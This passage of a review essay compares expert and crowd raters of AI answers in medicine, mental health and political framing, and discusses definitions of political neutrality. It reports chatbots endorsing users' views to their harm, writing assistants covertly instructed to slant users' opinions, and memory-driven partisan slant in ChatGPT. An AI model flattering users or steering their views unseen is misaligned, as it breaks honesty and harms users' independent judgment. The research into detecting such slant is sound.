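The medical comparisons are much smaller. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three 2025 models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians clearly separated the models, rating ChatGPT's answers highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three about equally well. However, the physicians scored accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easy the advice was to act on. Some of the difference may therefore come from what each group was asked to rate.

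An older comparison did use the same scales. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, asked three specialists and three patients to rate answers about inflammatory bowel disease. The specialists rated doctors' answers as more accurate than ChatGPT's, while the patients did the opposite. The study tested a 2023 model, and three people per group is too few to say much about doctors or patients in general.

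*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines endorsement in mental health, a behaviour that users may welcome even when it harms them. A chatbot endorses a user's view when, for example, it agrees after an argument that the other person was entirely to blame. The paper distinguishes this from soothing, since a chatbot can comfort someone without agreeing, and from reframing, which offers another way to see the situation. Two clinically trained raters and a crowd of 94 US adults marked these behaviours in GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts, with about three crowd raters per reply.

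The crowd majority caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. Chi and colleagues describe this as a blind spot. The measures from signal detection theory suggest a milder diagnosis:

| Behaviour | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity d' | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.86 | 0.41 | 1.31 | −0.43 |
| Reframing | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Endorsement | 0.60 | 0.14 | 1.33 | 0.41 |

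By these figures, the crowd majority could tell whether endorsement was present as well as it could for soothing, but it was less inclined to report endorsement. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 30 instances, and individual crowd raters agreed with one another very little. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, since some users really have been treated badly.

### Where crowds do as well as experts

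Crowds and experts often agree on which answer is better overall, especially when one is much better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, described as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert, compared physicians' medication advice with ChatGPT's. Each preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of 70 cases. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists both rated AI answers above therapists' answers. In Yan and colleagues' study, the patients and specialists differed on accuracy but agreed that ChatGPT's answers were more complete.

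A developer who only wants to know which of two very different models people prefer may therefore get the same result from a crowd at a lower price. But this doesn't mean the crowd is suitable for finding errors. The three evaluators of medication advice agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, but their agreement on which answers contained factual errors was only 0.49. A rater can choose the better answer while missing the error that should have decided the choice, and missing the same kind of error in the next pair may lead the rater to choose the worse answer.

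### What explains the gap

Lack of knowledge is the obvious explanation, and the medication study partly supports it. The expert reported factual errors in 56% of ChatGPT's answers and 17% of the physicians', compared with 46% and 6% for the beginner. But the advanced evaluator reported errors in only 33% of ChatGPT's answers, fewer than the beginner did. Each level had only one evaluator, so individual habits could explain the whole pattern. The planted-fault test measures knowledge better because the wrong answers are known in advance.

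Knowledge of facts can't explain the disagreement about fiction, where readers had no facts to check. Attention to style explains more of it. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, experts reacted to style more than general readers did, the reverse of what developers usually worry about. The more likely an AI-detection program rated an excerpt to be AI-written, the less often MFA-trained readers chose it, while general readers were hardly put off. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among the trained readers. After further training removed most of the clichés from the AI's writing, the experts came to prefer the AI's excerpts. Training in a craft therefore seems to teach people to notice features that others either miss or enjoy.

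Style also matters to MultiPref's raters, but it isn't clear that experts and crowd workers respond to it differently. In a sample of 50 disputed MultiPref pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that differences in length contributed to 38% of the disputes, differences in formatting to 20%, and errors to 14%. They did not break these figures down by type of rater.

The effect of time is harder to assess because none of these comparisons deliberately varied it, and it often changes with expertise. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their MFA-trained readers $75 or $100 for ten comparisons and their general readers about $15 an hour. The trained readers may have judged differently partly because the higher pay let them read more slowly. The experiments on misleading answers described earlier show that people under time pressure approve many wrong answers, but they don't show that more time would close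 the gap with experts. A developer could test this by giving some crowd raters the same time and pay as experts.

The instructions given to raters affect what they report. When Chi and colleagues asked their crowd about overall helpfulness, replies written in the role of a friend scored 2.87 out of 4 and those written in the role of a therapist scored 2.78, which is nearly the same. The friend's replies contained more endorsement, and the crowd caught more than half of it when asked about it directly. A developer who collects only overall ratings doesn't get that information.

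Better questions have limits, however. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed much more on some questions than on others, but the questions they agreed on most were barely more likely to produce agreement between experts and the crowd (the correlation was 0.17). For agreement between experts and the language model, the correlation was 0.67. A question that is clear to a specialist may still be unclear to a crowd rater, or the crowd rater may not read the guidelines closely. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people paid for very short tasks tend not to.

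### When raters have no settled preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no preference at all. All the explanations above assume that they have one, and that ignorance, haste or a vague question distorts it. The paper draws on the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were barely related. Converse's successors call these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

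Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. A constructed preference carries some information about what the rater values, but it may change with the wording or the order of the answers. They also separate both from differences in interpretation. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can answer consistently, so asking them again won't reveal that they read the word differently.

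Researchers tested whether raters were consistent in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers out of 100, they found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of repeat ratings moved by more than 30 points when only the wording of the request changed. One person gave the maximum score to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

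These inconsistencies did not average out, because less consistent raters also tended to find requests less harmful. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which shows how much the labels depend on which raters are kept. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since a person can be consistently too strict.

More than half of the 44 cases in the PRISM classification were non-attitudes, but the researchers had selected those cases for being inconsistent, so the figure doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are in preference data as a whole. Some of the raters may have been careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. They also accept that raters probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

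The study did not compare experts with crowds, so it is unclear whether non-attitudes explain the gap between them. Purely random answers would make crowd raters disagree with one another, but they would not make a whole crowd lean one way. General readers in the fiction study had close to chance agreement on writing quality (kappa = 0.08), yet they chose excerpts from prompted AI 57% of the time, with the order of the excerpts randomised. This suggests a weak shared preference with a lot of noise. That preference could still be constructed if many readers responded to the same surface feature, such as smooth sentences.

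A developer can cheaply test whether inconsistent ratings explain part of the gap between experts and crowd raters by showing both groups some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the order of the answers swapped and "no preference" as an option. If crowd raters change their choices much more often than experts, inconsistency accounts for part of the gap. If both groups repeat their original choices and still disagree, they want different things from an answer.

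### Why experts disagree with one another

Experts' verdicts can be unstable too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine specialists scored AI-written business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. About three months later, experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper does not report how many scores this covers, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight, so the result illustrates that experts can change their scores but is weak evidence of how often they do.

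The experts also described their criteria in a questionnaire. Lin and colleagues adapted a language model to each expert through model editing, which makes small changes to a model's internal weights, and measured how often the model gave exactly the expert's score. Adding the expert's stated criteria to the background information lowered this accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. They infer that expert judgment is partly tacit, meaning that experts use knowledge they can't fully put into words.

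That is plausible, but the experiment allows other explanations. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and may have made poor use of the extra text. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have described reasons they worked out later. Still, an expert's written criteria may not reproduce the expert's verdicts, so it is safer for a developer to have a second expert apply the criteria to fresh answers and see whether the scores match.

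Disagreement also depends on what the experts have to judge. The adapted models matched experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time, but matched their scores for innovativeness only 4% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that scores are harder to predict when they depend on outside knowledge or values rather than on the proposal's text. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because judging it seems to require outside knowledge, yet it was among the easier qualities to predict.

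The studies of emotional support give clearer examples because they measured agreement between experts directly. Kumar and colleagues' experts had a median kappa of 0.77 when judging whether a reply contained practical advice, which they could see in the text, but only 0.29 when judging whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experience. Chi and colleagues' two clinically trained raters had a kappa of 0.80 for soothing and 0.40 for endorsement. The "expert-confirmed" cases that the crowd missed were therefore cases where two hesitant experts happened to agree.

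Experts may also agree on the facts but imagine different users. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) traces some disagreements about computer code to assumptions the task left open. One judge may favour code that is fast on average, while another favours code that never becomes very slow. About a fifth of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined similarly arose because the prompt allowed more than one reasonable reading.

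Two housing lawyers could disagree about the eviction question in the same way. Both know the deadline, but one wants the answer to explain how to appeal late, and the other thinks this would confuse a tenant who still has time. If the developer asks only which answer is better, their disagreement looks like ordinary rater error. The developer could instead ask separately whether the deadline is correct and whether the answer should cover late appeals. The first question would produce a reliable label, and the second would identify a choice about the product.

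## What lay raters miss in political framing

The eviction question has a correct deadline, so an expert can say whether an answer got it wrong. But a political answer can favour one side through emphasis, omission, attribution or word choice even when every fact it states is true. This is called framing, and a rater who carefully checks every fact can still miss it.

### Six forms of framing

Suppose a user asks how a rent cap has worked in an invented city. The law limits rent rises for sitting tenants to 3% a year. Official figures show that these tenants' rents rose by 5% over two years, compared with 12% in neighbouring towns. Permits for new flats fell by 20% in the city and by 15% in the neighbouring towns. A landlords' association complains about the fall in permits, and a tenants' union denies that there was one. Both of these answers are consistent with the facts:

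> Answer A: The rent cap shields families from runaway rent rises. In two years, tenants' rents rose 5%, compared with 12% in neighbouring towns. Landlords say permits for new flats have fallen, while the tenants' union says they have not. The city must now decide how to extend this protection to people who are moving home.

> Answer B: The city's price controls limit what owners may charge for their own property. In two years, permits for new flats fell by 20%. Tenant activists claim that rents have risen more slowly than in neighbouring towns. The city must now decide how to repair the damage to its housing supply.

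| Form of framing | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | "shields families", "runaway" | "price controls", "their own property", "activists" |
| Selective emphasis | Gives figures only for rents | Gives a figure only for permits |
| Omission | Leaves out the 20% fall in permits | Leaves out the 15% fall in neighbouring towns |
| Uneven attribution | States the rent figures as fact but attributes the fall in permits to landlords | States the fall in permits as fact but attributes the slower rent rises to activists, who "claim" it |
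| Smuggled premise | The cap ought to cover more people | The cap caused the fall in permits |
| False balance | Treats the fall in permits as an open dispute, although official figures settle it | None |

A careful reader can find the loaded words and smuggled premises in the text, but a rater has to know the permit figures or look them up to notice the omissions and false balance. A rater can't tell from answer B that permits also fell in the neighbouring towns, a fact that suggests the cap caused only a small part of the fall.

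News coverage contains the same devices. *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* gives examples of wording that can induce bias, such as the label "illegal aliens" and the metaphor of a "wave" of immigrants that "flooded" a country. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* describes how partisan outlets play down scandals about politicians they favour and play up the faults of those they dislike, which an outlet can do without using loaded words.

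### Crowd raters and trained students on the same sentences

The most direct comparison of lay and trained raters covers only loaded words. For *MBIC* (2021), Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues collected 1,700 sentences from about 1,000 articles by eight US news outlets, choosing ones that might show bias through word choice. They hired 784 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site. Nearly all were native English speakers, and more than half had higher education. Each rater read instructions with examples, answered one control question, and then judged 20 sentences. Ten raters judged each sentence, marking the words that induced bias and then labelling the whole sentence as biased or impartial.

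In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) had eight trained raters label the same 1,700 sentences. The experts in BABE ("Bias Annotations By Experts") were master's students in subjects such as data science, psychology and intercultural communication. They had expertise in recognising biased wording but not in American politics. The researchers chose students with grades in the top 20% and gave them much longer instructions. During each student's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss labels the students had already submitted. Students had to give reasons for their labels, and the researchers discarded all of one student's work because the reasons were inadequate.

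| On the same 1,700 sentences | Crowd raters (MBIC) | Trained students (BABE) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per sentence | 10 | 8 |
| Agreement on whether a sentence is biased (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Sentences labelled biased | 59.9% | 43.9% |
| Words marked as biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |

If raters call about half of all sentences biased, an alpha of 0.21 means that two raters disagree on about 40% of sentences, and an alpha of 0.39 means that they disagree on about 30%. The training helped, but the students still disagreed often. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value.

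The crowd marked more than twice as many words as the students, so it did not simply overlook bias. In signal detection terms, the crowd may have had a lower threshold for marking a word. The rules for counting words don't explain the difference, because the students' rule was slightly easier to meet. BABE, the students' dataset, counted a word if three of eight raters marked it, while MBIC, the crowd's dataset, required four of ten. Pay may explain some of it. Crowd raters earned a small bonus for each marked word that someone else had also marked, and lost a little for each word that nobody else had. That could encourage people to mark any word that looked emotional. The students earned €15 an hour and labelled about 40 sentences an hour, or about 38 cents per label.

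These totals can't show which group was right, or even how many of the students' 746 biased sentences were among the crowd's 1,018. Higher agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because people who discuss examples every week tend to agree more even if they converge on a mistaken standard. Dropping a rater whose reasons were weak could also raise agreement. The students also differed from the crowd in selection, instructions, practice and pay, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

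In *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection*, Spinde, Krieger and colleagues (2021) compared two crowd-work sites using 100 sentences from a set of 1,700. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.10 on Mechanical Turk and 0.14 on Prolific, so changing sites made little difference. Two trained raters reached 0.42, but they rated the full set, so this comparison is also limited.

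There is some evidence that crowds do miss loaded words. The BABE paper cites a 2013 study of Wikipedia by Recasens and colleagues, in which crowd workers struggled to identify biased words that a statistical classifier could detect. But a developer who relied on the MBIC crowd would have received too many complaints about wording, at least by the students' standard. A reward model trained on those labels might learn to penalise vivid language but not answer B's missing comparison with other towns.

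Neither dataset tests whether raters notice what a text leaves out, because both groups saw single sentences without the surrounding article. Fan and colleagues, whose 2019 dataset the BABE paper describes, distinguished lexical bias, which comes from word choice, from informational bias, which comes from tangential or speculative information that sways the reader. But both kinds of bias come from what a text includes. To test for omissions, a developer would need to show raters whole answers and get gold labels from people who know the missing facts.

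### Crowds that matched the experts

Crowds can do well on political text when the task is simpler. In Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, political scientists and graduate students read 18,263 sentences from British party manifestos published between 1987 and 2010, as did 1,488 crowd workers from 49 countries. Both groups followed the same instructions to decide whether each sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and to place it on a five-point scale from left to right, or from liberal to conservative. They saw each sentence with two sentences on either side and weren't told which party wrote it.

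The crowd and the experts gave each manifesto nearly the same average score. Their agreement was 0.95 for economic policy and 0.84 for social policy, where 1 means identical scores. The crowd also detected Labour's move to the right between 1987 and 1997. In a separate test on immigration, the crowd's placement of eight parties correlated at 0.96 with an independent expert survey. The test took five hours and cost $360. When the researchers repeated it two months later, the correlation was 0.94.

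Crowd workers had to label eight of ten gold sentences correctly to pass an entry test. More gold sentences were hidden among the later tasks, and workers who fell below 80% lost the job. This screening kept out careless workers, but it doesn't show that the rest could handle subtle cases, because the experts had agreed unanimously on the gold sentences. The experts disagreed even about the policy area of roughly 65% of the sentences they labelled in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos.

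The crowd's success depended heavily on averaging. A manifesto has about 1,000 sentences, and with five judgments per sentence, each estimate combines about 5,000 judgments. Five raters judging a five-sentence chatbot answer would supply 25. If errors are independent, the average for the answer has about 14 times as much random error as the average for the manifesto (√(5,000/25)). Benoit and colleagues also say their method works only if the crowd isn't systematically biased.

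A manifesto is also written to tell voters where a party stands. Raters of answers A and B would have a harder task, because each answer appears to report on a policy rather than argue about it. The manifesto results therefore support using a screened crowd to place overt political arguments on a scale, but they provide little evidence on whether the same people would notice a missing comparison in an answer that sounds neutral.

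Language models now do well on a task between these two. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to score transcripts of US television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Three trained research assistants scored 250 of the same segments, which were about 800 words each. The model agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.87 compared with 0.88). Four other models, including some with different reported political leanings, matched the assistants about as well.

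Those kappas are far higher than BABE's alpha of 0.39, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Raters have more evidence in five minutes of a partisan talk show than in one sentence, and a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. The model did less well at identifying how each segment was slanted. Across eight specific features, such as blaming Democrats or reinforcing Republican viewpoints, it found 61% to 82% of the cases the humans had marked. The model disagreed with the humans about as much as they disagreed with one another.

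The same study suggests what raters should look for. In a statistical model that predicted the slant score from the eight features, reinforcing Republican viewpoints moved a segment 17 points to the right and reinforcing Democratic ones moved it 10 points to the left. Inflammatory language moved it by only about one point. Both sides use such language (Fox News in 34% of segments, CNN in 10%), so it can be important without revealing much about direction on a left-right scale. A rater who looks mainly for heated words will have little idea which side a calm text favours, or whether it favours one at all.

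### Slant that readers don't notice

Ordinary users are in a harder position than any of these raters, because nobody asks them to look for slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About 1,000 of them had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

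People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that it was good for society. In a later survey, 45% of them said so, compared with 35% of the control group. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% disagreed that the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable when it supported their view. That rose to 30% when it opposed their view, but more than half still called it balanced.

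People could see the slant when they were asked to look for it. The researchers hired 500 other people to read individual sentences from the posts and say whether each argued that social media was good, bad, both or neither. The raters agreed with one another fairly well (kappa = 0.76), and they labelled 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions as supporting the side it had been told to support. They had a specific question to answer and no essay to write, while the users judged the assistant as a whole after working with it. A developer who asks only whether an answer is "balanced and reasonable" may therefore miss slant that the same raters could identify if asked which side each sentence supports.

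Newer experiments give similar results. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and fracking. Most people who saw slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and their opinions moved toward its side. In the first experiment, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second, neither warning participants about the slant before they wrote nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

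Omissions are difficult to notice because a reader has to think of what could have been there. A smaller study, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), illustrates this. People wrote film reviews with an assistant biased toward either praise or criticism, and most said they hadn't noticed the bias. After the researchers told one writer about it, the writer realised that the assistant had never suggested anything negative.

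People notice more often when they talk to a chatbot about politics. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known policies and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants from both parties moved toward the slant of the model they had used. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

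In the slanted conditions, 54% of participants correctly said that their model was biased. To interpret that figure, we would also need the share of people who called the neutral model biased. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues has a related gap. Its control group had no assistant, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people wrongly call a neutral one slanted.

Participants who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and people weren't randomly assigned to notice it. The result still matters for hiring raters, because someone who knows an answer is slanted may prefer it anyway.

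The researchers also used a language model to label how the three versions argued. The versions did not differ significantly in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, although the result was close (p = 0.07). They differed clearly in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. The conservative version talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a fairer society and vulnerable residents. All of these are legitimate reasons to spend money. The slant came from choosing some reasons over others, so a rater who examined each reason separately would find nothing to mark.

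People may prefer a distorted text even when they know about the distortion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, with and without AI help. More than 11,000 readers then judged the writers without knowing who had used AI. The AI-assisted writers seemed more opinionated, among other changes. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. The researchers used the data to train reward models that reduced the distortions people objected to, but users accepted the resulting text less often.

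This is especially a problem for preference judgments. A rater can see the slant, dislike it, and still choose the slanted answer because it reads better. As with the friendly endorsements that crowds missed in mental health chats, a separate question about slant would record an objection that doesn't show up in the overall preference.

### Emphasis in election answers

Slant in a real product may be much weaker than in these experiments, where researchers instructed the models to take sides. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, measured slant in ChatGPT in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 ChatGPT users let a browser extension ask political questions through their own accounts. The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's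 memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without knowing which answers had used the memory.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The project found no substantial differences in the sources or tone of the answers, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

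These results are preliminary, and the conclusion about emphasis rests partly on ruling out other explanations. The ratings also depend on two AI judges, which might miss the same things. But a constant political lean in the judges wouldn't explain why answers moved left for Democrats and right for Republicans.

An average shift this small is almost impossible to notice in a single answer. A test comparing two separate sets of answers would need about 1,570 answers in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Princeton group needed fewer users because it compared answers to the same question within each account. Some individual shifts were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who asked whom to vote for and named protecting democracy as the main concern received an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with it on.

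Hired raters are badly placed to find this kind of slant. If they judge answers from a fresh account, without a real user's history, they never see the personalised ones. Users who do see them may not notice the slant either, because it favours their own side. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of people objected when the slant matched their views. A company that tests its model for political bias without personalisation would also miss it.

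### The hostile media effect

People can also see slant that isn't there. Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers the same US network coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre. *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* recounts that each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. Researchers call this the hostile media effect. A later meta-analysis of 34 studies found a moderate average effect, which was stronger the more involved people were in the issue.

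The apparent source of a text also affects how people judge it. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) reports two experiments with about 800 people each, on police conduct and COVID-19 rules in the United States. Partisans saw neutral coverage as biased when it came from an outlet on the other side, even after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier beliefs about the outlet and the news. The manifesto study removed a similar cue by leaving out party names. A developer can do the same by hiding which company's model wrote an answer.

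This seems to conflict with the writing-assistant experiments, in which most people failed to notice slant even against their own view, but the conditions were different. According to *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, the effect is strongest when the issue is divisive, the reader is highly involved and the text comes from mass media with a large and vulnerable audience. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and their assistant was a private writing tool. Strong partisans judging answers on abortion or immigration will probably behave more like the viewers of the Beirut coverage.

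Partisan raters may therefore accept slant toward their own side and object to answers that favour neither. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans call a neutral answer biased, each group believing that it favours the other party. A majority vote will label the answer biased. If the developer had also asked which side the answer favoured, it would have seen the two groups give opposite replies, a sign that something other than the answer's slant might explain the verdicts. The same ambiguity affects any large survey that asks the public how slanted AI answers are.

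The mix of raters also matters when partisans notice real slant. Liberals outnumbered conservatives in the MBIC crowd, and raters with similar politics agreed with one another more, especially the liberals. If six liberals and four conservatives judge each sentence, and each group notices only slant against itself, a sentence slanted against liberals gets six of the ten votes and is labeled "biased", while an equally slanted sentence against conservatives gets four and passes as impartial. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would make this result more consistent but no fairer. A developer who kept only the raters with the highest agreement might remove the conservatives altogether.

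### Coded and local phrases

Some loaded words are hard to recognise because their political meaning is local. In the United States, a "right-to-work law" bars contracts that require employees to pay union fees. A fluent English speaker in another country could reasonably think it guarantees people a job. In Northern Ireland, calling a city "Derry" or "Londonderry" can signal which community the speaker sympathises with, but someone from elsewhere may see only two names for the same place.

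This could affect many rating programmes, since developers often hire internationally. Of the InstructGPT raters who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. But there is little direct evidence on how often foreign raters miss coded phrases. The manifesto study comes closest. Only about 15% of its crowd workers were in the United Kingdom, yet the group placed British parties accurately. However, manifestos mostly state their policies openly, and a worker could misread a few local phrases in 1,000 sentences without changing the average much.

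A developer can use the planted-fault test to measure this problem. One version of an answer uses the coded phrase and the other a plain description, such as "a law against compulsory union fees" instead of "right-to-work law". Local and foreign raters then say which side each version favours. If only the local raters' judgments change with the wording, the developer can give the foreign raters a glossary and test them again on phrases both in and outside it. If they improve only on the listed phrases, they have learned the list, and someone with local knowledge will still have to find the phrases missing from it.

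## Deciding whose judgment counts on political neutrality

Raters who spot every loaded phrase and missing figure can still disagree about what a neutral answer would say. In an answer about rent caps, one rater may want more about the tenants a cap protects, and another more about the people who can't find a flat. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because it is subjective, and that developers can only approximate it. A developer therefore has to choose whose idea of neutrality to use: its own, the public's, the opposing sides' or experts'.

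### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three reasons for a developer to act on a rater's verdict. Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. Under *evidence*, their verdicts help the developer learn a fact about the world or what a community believes. Under *authority*, the raters represent the wider population, and the developer accepts their decision even when it disagrees.

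Each role calls for different people. Suppose a user in the invented city asks, "Has the rent cap worked, and should the city keep it?"

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can learn the company's policy | Which answer best fits our policy on political topics? | Compare them with the company's own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | People who can read housing statistics | Does the answer report the permits correctly? | Compare them with one another and with the official figures |
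| Evidence about a community | A representative sample of residents | Would most people here find this answer fair? | Not by agreement, since residents really do differ |
| Authority | A random, representative group whose decision the company has agreed to accept | Should the assistant recommend a policy or only set out the arguments? | Not by agreement or by the company's labels |

The role also determines what to do with a rater who often disagrees with the rest. A company that wants raters to apply its own policy can drop that rater, and the rater is probably wrong about the permit figures. But a representative group stops being representative if the company removes its dissenters.

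Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally passed over candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This approach is coherent, but a company that uses it can't also claim that the public made the decisions. Coyne warns that such claims let a company appear to hand over responsibility it has kept.

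The best argument for relying on the developer's own judgment is that someone clearly remains responsible for the answers. Companies also have a legitimate interest in how their products respond. The main objection is that a few unelected people would decide how politics is presented to millions of users. For this reason, Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversies, including whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. A representative group could reasonably decide whether the model should answer, but its vote has no bearing on who won.

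### The public

Slanted answers affect users, and a developer can survey thousands of them without first deciding who counts as an expert. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall surveyed 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* summarises the 180,126 assessments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

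One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people rated them as less slanted. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans makes these results harder to dismiss, because the hostile media effect can't explain why many Democrats saw slant toward their own side.

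The main objection is that people may perceive a true statement as slanted because it helps one side. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, because their topics mostly involved trade-offs between values that facts can't settle, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant. They still caution that perceived slant should be only one of several criteria. On the rent cap, for example, the public might rate an answer as more left-wing if it mentions that permits also fell in neighbouring towns. A developer that trained its model only to lower perceived slant could teach it to leave that fact out.

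### Both sides equally

A survey of the whole public gives the larger side more influence. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should instead win as much approval as possible from each side, and the same amount from both. Stray calls this *maximum equal approval*. He rejects a simpler definition, that a neutral model should never change anyone's political views. A model trained to leave voting intentions unchanged would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

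Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give a formal version:

y* = the answer y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. P is the Pareto frontier, which contains every answer that no other answer beats. One answer beats another if it raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. These invented scores show how the rule works for the rent cap:

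| Answer | Supporters of the cap | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the cap | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Argues against the cap | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Gives both cases, with correct figures | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refuses to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that gives both cases. That answer has the smallest gap of the three that remain, so it wins. A survey of the whole public could give a different result. If 80% of residents support the cap, the answer that argues for it has an average approval of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the answer that gives both cases.

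#### Testing the idea

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 divisive US issues with 7,434 participants. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts and collected five models' answers to them. They also had one of the models, GPT-5.4, argue for each side and write a balanced answer with a short paragraph on each side. Participants gave their own position on an issue, read one answer without knowing its source, and rated it.

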